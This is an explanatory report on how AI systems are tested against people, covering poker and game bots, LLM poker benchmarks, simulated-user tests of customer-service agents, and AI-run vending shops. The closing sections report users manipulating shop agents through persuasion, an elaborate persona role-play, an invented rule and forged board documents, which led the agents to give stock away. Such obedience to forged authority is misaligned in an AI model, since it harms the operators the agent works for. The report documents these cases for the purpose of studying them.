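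Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. The totals for each pair are more informative than these individual results, because much of the luck of the cards cancels out. Kim and Li together won about 150 mbb/hand, and Polk and Les about 33.

The result is better read as a human win than as a tie, although it missed the usual standard of proof. The measured margin of 91.6 mbb/hand is as far from 183 as from zero, so a true human advantage of 183 would fit the result as well as no advantage would. The margin was also smaller than some between leading professionals. Kim had beaten another specialist by about 139 mbb/hand over 15,000 hands, and Polk had beaten one by about 247.

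Even a true tie would have been hard to predict from Tartanian7's record. Ganzfried writes that the team "had no idea what to expect", because it had tested its programs only against other programs. Sandholm likewise said that the team had not known how Claudico would do against players of this quality.

The professionals had seen Tartanian7 play before the match, and on many nights they spent hours searching the day's hands for Claudico's weaknesses. Claudico did not track how its opponents played. Polk thought its biggest weakness was that it got the size of the pot wrong, but nobody has measured how much of the 91.6 came from this error.

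### How DeepStack avoided the simplified game

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built, solves the next part of the hand each time it has to act, using the actual cards and pot, rather than preparing a complete strategy in advance. It therefore never has to convert an opponent's bet to a size it has prepared for.

Hidden cards make this harder than in chess, because the value of a position depends on which hands each player would have reached it with. DeepStack therefore keeps two lists. One gives the probability of each hand it could hold, given its actions so far. The other gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win from that point. If each new solution keeps the opponent within those limits, DeepStack can replace its earlier plan without becoming more exploitable.

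In the first two betting rounds, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. The DeepStack team trained the main networks on 11 million poker situations with random pots, shared cards and hand probabilities, deliberately including situations that good play would seldom produce. KataGo, by contrast, trained mostly on positions from its own games.

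DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes for its own actions and its opponent's replies. This lets it choose an action in about three seconds on average, but it also means the mathematical guarantee of near-equilibrium play does not fully apply.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by an average of 492 mbb/hand. After a correction that removes much of the luck, the estimate was 486, with a 95% margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat them by an average of 394. Ten of those 11 wins were statistically significant. The exception was against the best finisher, who lost by an estimated 70, with a margin of error of 119.

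The gap between DeepStack's 486 and Claudico's −91.6 reflects different human opponents as well as a better program. Claudico faced four leading specialists over 20,000 hands each. DeepStack's opponents only had to describe themselves as professional poker players, and none was asked to play more than 3,000 hands. Only the top three of them won prizes, so players who were far behind had little reason to continue.

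Local best response gives a more direct comparison with the older programs. It lost to DeepStack in every setting tested, by 383 to 775 mbb/hand. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the older programs' most obvious weaknesses, but does not show that DeepStack was unexploitable. Local best response also lost to Full Cards when limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, even though a better attacker could have won 90 mbb/hand with the same bets.

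Libratus, Carnegie Mellon's successor to Claudico, used a related method near the end of each hand and beat four specialists in January 2017.

### Language models against a near-equilibrium opponent

The computer poker competition ended in 2018. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, in which programs play against GTO Wizard AI. This program, made by a company that sells tools for studying poker, calculates a close approximation of an equilibrium strategy as it plays. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of the last competition, by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands.

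In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for language models that had each played 5,000 hands without outside tools. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb/hand. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362, more than twice as much as a program that folded every hand.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand with an ordinary prompt. The loss fell to 57 when software described the situation, supplied advice written by expert players and narrowed the choice of actions. The software also lost 132 when it chose the actions itself, so the combination did better than either part alone.

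| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI, mbb/hand |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 80 |
| Expert rules alone | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 178 |
| Slumbot | 194 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
| Folding every hand | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

Many of the smaller gaps are within sampling error. The figure for folding is below 750 because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated that no major language model had beaten its program.

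GPT-5.3 lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but this does not mean it would beat Slumbot. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that the language models it tested lost to traditional poker algorithms. The language models misunderstood facts about the game, relied on rules of thumb and sometimes acted against their own reasoning.

Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own hand about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. GPT-4 once read a board with three fives as having five fives.

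The benchmark measures only some of the mistakes that matter. Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A player makes a frequency mistake by taking an action that belongs in an equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely.

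The earlier bluffing example, with a pot and a bet of 100 chips each, shows the difference. An equilibrium opponent calls half of the bets, so betting a hand that is certain to win earns 150 chips on average, while checking it earns 100. Checking is an expected-value mistake, and the opponent gains from it without having to notice it.

Never bluffing is a frequency mistake. It loses nothing against an opponent who keeps calling half of the bets, but an opponent who notices can gain by calling less often. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it would not punish this mistake.

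Language models probably make many frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues found that the models tend to play the hand they hold without accounting for how they would play the other hands they could have. When GPT-5.3 faces an opening raise, for example, it raises again only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An opponent who recognised this pattern could fold more often when GPT-5.3 raised again. Provost and colleagues think the models are highly exploitable, but did not measure how exploitable they are.

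Slumbot's results suggest that a program that loses modestly to a near-equilibrium opponent can lose far more to one that targets its weaknesses. GTO Wizard AI, which plays near equilibrium, won 194 mbb/hand from Slumbot, while local best response, which targets weaknesses, won 4,020 mbb/hand from the 2016 version. The two versions of Slumbot may differ, and part of the gap comes from local best response's access to Slumbot's exact probabilities.

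These losses do not show how language models would perform against people. Most people make expected-value mistakes too, so a model that loses to GTO Wizard AI could still beat ordinary players. A professional who studied the model's play might win more from it than GTO Wizard AI does. The poker tournament announced in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) can't show this either, because the models play only each other. Provost and colleagues propose adding opponent modelling to their benchmark so that it also penalises frequency mistakes.

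## Human opponents who learn and share what they find

GTO Wizard AI does not exploit a language model's habits, however many hands the two play. The professionals who beat Claudico spent their nights looking for weaknesses in its play. A program that never changes can lose more often as such opponents study it, so its early results may not predict its later ones.

### Attempts, memory and sharing

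People are more likely to find a weakness the more games they play. If each game has probability p of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that n games reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. A developer who runs 1,000 test games has about a 9.5% chance of finding the weakness. If the public then plays 100,000 games, the chance that nobody finds it is about 1 in 22,000. The developer would need about 30,000 test games for a 95% chance of finding it first.

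When a player discovers a trick that beats the program, the program loses only one game from the discovery itself. Further losses depend on whether that player remembers the trick and whether other players hear about it. Suppose 1,000 people play 100 games each, the trick always works, and the program wins every other game.

| What players do after finding the trick | Expected losses in 100,000 games |
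|---|---|
| Forget it | 10 |
| Remember it but tell nobody | About 500 |
| Tell everybody at once | About 90,000 |

The number of attempts is the same in all three cases. About ten people find the trick, on average halfway through their games, so memory multiplies the losses by about 50. Sharing has a much larger effect because the first discovery comes after about 10,000 games on average, and everyone can use the trick in the remaining 90,000.

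These figures assume that anyone who hears about the trick can carry it out. If only one player in ten can, sharing leads to about 9,000 losses instead of 90,000.

A constant p is also a simplification. Someone who keeps adjusting a tactic that nearly worked may find a weakness much sooner than someone who is just trying to win. But if everyone plays in similar ways, a weakness can remain undiscovered through years of public play, as KataGo's did.

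A single knowledgeable or persistent opponent can expose a program's weaknesses. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur Go player, gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 extra stones, where the usual maximum between people is nine, and still won. Persistence helped Jeffery Xiong in the queen-for-knight challenge against Leela.

### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Both sides also have creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy. Some tournaments include one-on-one games, and in 2017 OpenAI used self-play to train a bot for these.

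OpenAI (2018) reports that the first version of its bot, in March 2017, beat other bots but "got confused against humans". The developers then randomised the health, speed and starting level of the units during training so that the bot met more varied situations, and it began to beat people. When a tester later kept beating the bot, the developers increased the randomisation and the tester started to lose.

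OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a week of games against leading players in August. On the Monday, the bot won eight of nine games against three current or former professionals. Its only loss was to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight it would normally have won, then used the wand to recover. The bot had never played anyone with an early wand because its training had not included that purchase, which the developers then added.

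By Wednesday, a new version had beaten Arteezy, another top professional, 10–0. On Thursday, an updated version beat Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called that version unbeatable, but he apparently won two of three games against Wednesday's version.

OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the game's main tournament, where people played over 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means. They found three kinds of trick that worked:

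- A player could repeatedly get the bot's creeps to give chase as soon as they appeared, and lead dozens of them around the map until the bot's tower eventually fell.
- A player could buy two items that gave a large speed advantage at the start, use them to kill the bot early, and then try to get the one further kill needed to win.
- A very skilled player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five attacks in quick succession.

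Some of these tricks are easier to pass on than others. Anyone can copy a list of items to buy, though they would still have to get the second kill. The quick attacks worked for several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000, in a game where 58% of players are rated below 3,000. The event showed that the bot had weaknesses, but OpenAI did not report how many of the games people won, so the effect of those weaknesses on its win rate is unknown.

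People can also improve against a bot without finding a particular flaw. According to OpenAI, dozens of professionals used this one for practice in the months after the tournament. Blitz, a professional commentator who had played the bot, said it had made one-on-one games faster because everyone had adapted to keep up with it.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game with a limited choice of heroes. It also learned through self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones. On April 13, 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

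OpenAI (2019) wrote that it knew clever strategies could exploit its one-on-one bot, but did not know whether they could also exploit OpenAI Five. To find out, it let anyone play against OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21, in an event called Arena.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play began. Without those games, the system won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

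One team won ten games, almost a quarter of all the human wins. By OpenAI's totals, the other 28 winning teams had only 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three in a row, but this doesn't fit those totals.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the ten-win team played. The team avoided large fights, attacked undefended buildings, and intercepted the bots' creeps before they could help attack its base. The players also used invisibility to escape, which the bots handled badly. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings so they could destroy the main building quickly once it was exposed.

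Players discussed the bots' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, but this did not lead to many more wins. The first win came after 459 games, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had won after 1,000 games. If each had won once by then, people won 0.3% of the first 1,000 games and 0.6% of the rest. With so few wins, the increase could easily be luck.

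Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, says in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that the community catalogued the system's weaknesses but found no exploits that were easy to carry out. The ten-win team's method supports this, because five people had to coordinate it through a long game, which makes it much harder to copy than a list of items to buy.

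Most teams also had little time to practise, since they played only 2.3 games on average. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies they played about 175 games in total, or six each. The extra games may have helped them, but stronger teams may also have been more willing to keep playing.

Arena is therefore good evidence that most teams will not beat OpenAI Five within a few games, but weaker evidence that the system had no easy exploits left to find. A weakness that appears in an average of one game in 10,000 would have only about a 52% chance of appearing at all in 7,257 games.

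It is also unclear whether every team faced the same version. WIN.gg says that OpenAI turned off learning during the event, but OpenAI's paper says the training run ended on April 22, the day after the event closed.

OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch that beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games. The paper reports no public games for that version, so nobody knows whether the ten-win team's method would have worked against it.

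### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Arena's players had four days to find weaknesses in OpenAI Five. The professionals who played the poker program Libratus in January 2017 had 20 days, but the program changed each night. Jason Les and Dong Kim, who had played Claudico in 2015, returned with two other specialists, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou.

Libratus beat four professional poker players by 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2018) report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the margin was 147 mbb/hand and that all four players lost.

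The developers' tests against machines had suggested a much closer match. Brown says in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max* (Pempus) that Libratus had beaten Claudico by 100 to 120 mbb/hand. People had beaten Claudico by 91.6 mbb/hand, so the developers expected Libratus to beat people only narrowly.

According to Brown, the professionals won much of their 2015 margin over Claudico by exploiting its weaknesses, while Libratus beat Claudico without trying to exploit it. Libratus lacked those weaknesses, so the professionals lost much of their advantage when they played it. Comparing the professionals' and Libratus's margins against Claudico therefore made Libratus look weaker against people than it was.

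Libratus calculated an exact response to any bet in the last two betting rounds. In the first two, it usually followed a prepared strategy and rounded any bet size not in that strategy to one that was. Brown gives the example of an opening raise to 2.75 times the big blind, which Libratus would treat as a raise to three times.

Each night, software ranked the bet sizes that the four professionals had used in the first round by how often they had used each size and how far it was from one already in Libratus's strategy. It then calculated responses to the highest-ranked sizes and added those that were ready by morning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* says that the software repaired the three most important weaknesses each night.

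This process approximated an equilibrium response to each new bet size instead of looking for mistakes in the professionals' play, so the repairs would also help against other opponents.

The professionals received records of the day's hands every evening and studied them together. In the first week, they noticed that Libratus responded badly to certain opening bets. Brown says the developers knew about this weakness before the match but did not expect it to matter much. By the end of day six, the professionals were within 50,000 chips of Libratus, according to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017).

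That night, they decided to re-raise almost every hand, because in their records Libratus looked weak against a particular size of re-raise. The plan failed badly, and Brown thinks the pattern was due to chance.

Sharing can spread false discoveries as well as real ones. If a group checks 20 possible weaknesses, and each has a 5% chance of looking real by luck, the group has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false weakness. The professionals also played without the software that normally shows them statistics on their opponents during online games.

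Libratus won far more per hand after day six. If the players completed the same number of hands each day, it won at most 14 mbb/hand through day six and at least 204 mbb/hand afterwards. In *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017), Kim says that the professionals were "literally one step behind Libratus every day". Whenever they tried to exploit a weakness, either it had never existed or Libratus had repaired it.

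But this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the repairs. The difference between the two periods is only about twice its sampling error, and splitting the match at one of the professionals' best moments makes the change look larger. The professionals also lost chips through the failed re-raising plan, and Kim admitted making big mistakes out of frustration near the end. Nobody ran an unrepaired copy of Libratus, so it is unclear how much the repairs contributed to the final margin.

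In the earlier example, repairs could in principle prevent most of the losses. If everyone learns the trick as soon as someone finds it, the program loses about 90,000 of 100,000 games. If the developers remove the weakness 1,000 games after the discovery, the program loses only about 1,000. If every repair leaves another weakness that is just as hard to find, people win about 1,000 of every 11,000 games, or 9%.

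This kind of repair suited Libratus well because its developers knew in advance that unfamiliar bet sizes would cause errors and had a method for calculating a response to each one. KataGo's developer had no equivalent method for rings.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

DeepMind tried to find AlphaStar's weaknesses during training rather than during matches. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player chooses one of three races with different units.

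In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training AlphaStar in a league of programs. Some trained only to beat the current main versions, which then had to learn to counter them. The league produced almost 900 players over 44 days.

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that an earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. MaNa then won a live game by exploiting the program's poor handling of its units, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. His experience from the private matches may have helped, but DeepMind had also given the live version a more restricted view of the map, which may have made it weaker.

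Later that year, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know when they were facing it. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies. AlphaStar did not learn from these games.

The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race. Its ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275 across the races and placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

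Because the agents played anonymously, a player who noticed a strange mistake could not be sure that a program had made it, look for the same opponent again or tell others whom to target. The test was also short, since DeepMind used a separate agent for each race and each agent played only 30 games. A weakness that appears in 1% of games has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 30.

| Test | Attempts | Memory | Sharing |
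|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot at The International | Over 1,000 games | Games per player not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI Five in Arena | 7,257 games | Average of 2.3 games per team | Reddit and Discord |
| Libratus against professionals | 120,000 hands | Detailed records every evening | Nightly discussions among four players |
| Final AlphaStar on Battle.net | 90 games | Little use, because opponents did not know when they faced it | Little use, for the same reason |

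These tests differ in several ways at once, so their results cannot show how much each variable matters. Libratus won clearly against opponents who had good records and shared them every night, but it was also the only one of the four programs designed to repair weaknesses during the match. DeepMind could have revealed AlphaStar's accounts after the anonymous games and let the same people play it again. Any fall in its rating would then have estimated the combined effect of memory and sharing.

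## Language-model agents tested against simulated people

AlphaStar played against people, but tests of language-model agents often leave them out. A simulated user plays the customer, and every conversation starts afresh, so simulated users don't remember a trick that worked or pass it on. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) put the cost of their simulated tests at less than 3% of the cost of a human evaluation.

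### How a test with a simulated user works

Tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail task in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

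The simulated user receives these instructions, sometimes with a personality such as "detail-oriented". The agent never sees them, but it has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing a database of orders. The two models then take turns writing messages. The agent has to find out who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead, then make the changes the rules allow.

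A program scores the conversation. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages include any information the task required, such as the size of a refund. In a successor, tau²-bench, the simulated user can also act on the system the agent is working on.

The model that simulates the user partly determines how hard the test is. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that this model can leak information, invent facts or stop early. The agent then faces a different task from the intended one but is scored the same way.

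Even a simulated user that follows its script perfectly leaves out much of what people do. It is under no time pressure, so it has no reason to lose patience. It rarely haggles for more than the script mentions or makes an absurd request to see what happens. It also stops once it has dealt with the items on its list, whereas a person who wants a discount can ask again the next day in different words.

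### The same agent with people and with simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced tau-bench's simulated user with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in the script and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations.

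The team then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Its highest success rate was 77.8%, 14 points above its rate with people. With roughly 500 conversations on each side, that gap is about five times its sampling error, which is too large to be explained by chance alone, even for the highest of 31 results.

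The simulated customers were easier to deal with. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns.

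Tests with simulated users can also underestimate how well an agent performs with people. Four of the 31 models simulating users had extra training to imitate users or sound human, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing. One of the four sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 retail tasks on which their GPT-4o agent had succeeded exactly half the time when GPT-4o also played the customer. About 340 people each attempted four of the tasks.

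| Who played the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% |
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| Indian participants, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% |
| Nigerian participants, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% |
| Kenyan participants, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% |

The simulated success rate was almost exactly right for one group of Americans and 11 points too high for another, so no single rate could have been right for both. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the two dialect groups differed by 19 points. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, while the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

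Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks. The agent failed all five attempts at each of three tasks with simulated users, but succeeded on those tasks 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of that difference comes from sorting the tasks by their simulated results. A task with a true success rate of 30% will produce five failures in a row about 17% of the time, and an estimate of zero, if wrong, must be too low. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with Americans was 39.0%, but that gap is also uncertain because there were only three such tasks.

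Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, and the user for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. A developer who read only the simulated failures would probably spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

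Some of the users' errors may come from the role play itself, because participants can easily overlook an item in someone else's instructions. Real customers are less likely to forget what they came for, so these studies may understate success with them. But Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a language model judged to be careful role play, which probably removed some of the most difficult customers.

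People also disagreed with the automatic score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Neither judgment is simply right, because an agent that grants a forbidden refund can please the customer and still break the shop's rules.

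### Adding impatience and vagueness

Test designers have tried to make simulated users more difficult. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) includes an impatient customer who does not help the agent recover from mistakes and becomes curt when it asks too many questions. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes customers who wander off the subject, make threats or send half-finished messages.

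*ECom-Bench* (2025) measured how much such traits matter to an agent running on GPT-4o. With a calm, patient and clear customer, the agent succeeded 58.3% of the time. Anger alone lowered this to 55.0%, impatience to 48.1% and vagueness to 45.0%. With all three traits, the success rate was 40.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed in three out of three attempts fell from 30% to 10%. The researchers chose the 20 tasks because the customer's personality affected them, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

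Tests with these personas estimate how well the agent performs with each type of customer, u(system, o) in the earlier notation, but not the share of real customers who belong to each type, P(o). If 10% of customers were like the persona with the lowest success rate and the rest were like the one with the highest, the overall success rate would be 56.5%. If half were like each, it would be 49.2%. Choosing between these figures requires data about real customers.

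Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and displays of emotion became rarer. The gap between simulated and human success rates, averaged across difficulty levels, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

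Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, asking the simulated user only to limit its politeness. This changed the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks. The simulation became more accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and less accurate for speakers of Standard American English. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the human success rate was 61%, and a Llama model came closest to it with no persona. A ruder or more detailed simulated user may therefore be a good stress test, but developers can't assume that it gives a better forecast.

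### When the same model plays both sides

A simulated user may be especially easy for an agent to understand if both run on the same model or models from the same family. They may phrase requests alike and interpret ambiguous ones the same way, much as copies of DORA shared conventions in Diplomacy that people did not follow.

The measurements do not show that an agent consistently does better when the same model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.8% when GPT-4o also played the customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

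*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants that offer help without waiting for a request, each with three different models playing the user. It reports that the simulated users showed no bias towards their own model, because all three accepted Claude's suggestions most often. But Claude's lead over the least accepted assistant was about 26 points when Claude played the user and about 6 when Qwen did. Claude may favour suggestions like its own, or it may just be a more demanding user, which would widen the gap between good and bad assistants.

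The four assistants' success rates depended heavily on which model simulated the user, ranging from 13% to 26% with Claude and from 11% to 44% with Qwen.

Developers have also begun to train agents with simulated users, which creates the same risk as self-play. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by how well the assistants trained with it perform with people.

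### Whether simulated users rank agents correctly

A simulator that overstated every agent's success by the same amount would still help a developer choose the best agent. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each tested only one agent with people, so their results cannot show whether agents rank in the same order with people as they do in simulation.

Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, to solve a maths problem or write a document, and rate the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in similar conversations, and a language model gave the ratings. The researchers compared the average ratings from people with those from the language model in 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one of three difficulty levels or one of three document types.

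They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.61 means that people and simulated users agree on which of two groups did better about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

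Adding a profile of each user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, with about 79% and 75% agreement. The profiles described what the person knew or preferred and how they wrote, including message length and grammar, but the team extracted them from the same people's conversations with the assistants. A developer who has not yet tested a system with people would have to get profiles from elsewhere, and those might not fit the system's users.

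The correlations may also make the ranking of assistants look more reliable than it is. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings on harder maths problems, their ratings will be correlated even if they disagree about which assistants are better.

Results also vary from person to person. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 12 of those cases only one person reached the right answer. A ranking based on a few human conversations would therefore be unreliable as well.

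### A simulated shop

A real shop's customers aren't limited to a script like the simulated customers in tau-bench, so they can ask for anything, including a bargain that would ruin the shop. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has run both simulated shops and real ones.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a long time. Each task is simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but agents often perform worse as the simulation goes on. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

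TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulation with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. The simulation is hard mostly because it requires planning and keeping track of the business over a long period.

### The same kind of shop with real customers

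In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. Their agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to employees on Slack.

Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius found unusual suppliers quickly and refused orders for dangerous items. But employees talked it into discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold other metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

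Other offices had similar results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. At most sites, people tried to fool the agent several times a day.

One agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then paid the $1,000 out of that credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that filling the Happy Hour orders would have cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders.

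Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse the web and collect payment before ordering. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a clearer example of the shared-model problem than the tau-bench figures.

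Claudius's customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals, so the improved results partly reflect easier opponents. They could still fool it in other ways. One person claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

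In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try the shop for three weeks. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the older version of Claudius, running on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 colleagues.

One reporter took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule against charging, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

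After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while, the new version refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had used the Soviet story produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

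| Setting | Model | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated year | Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated | $8,017 at the end |
| Anthropic, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Employees | Lost money |
| Seven office machines | Six models | Over 500 users | No meaningful profit |
| Anthropic, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Employees | Few loss-making weeks |
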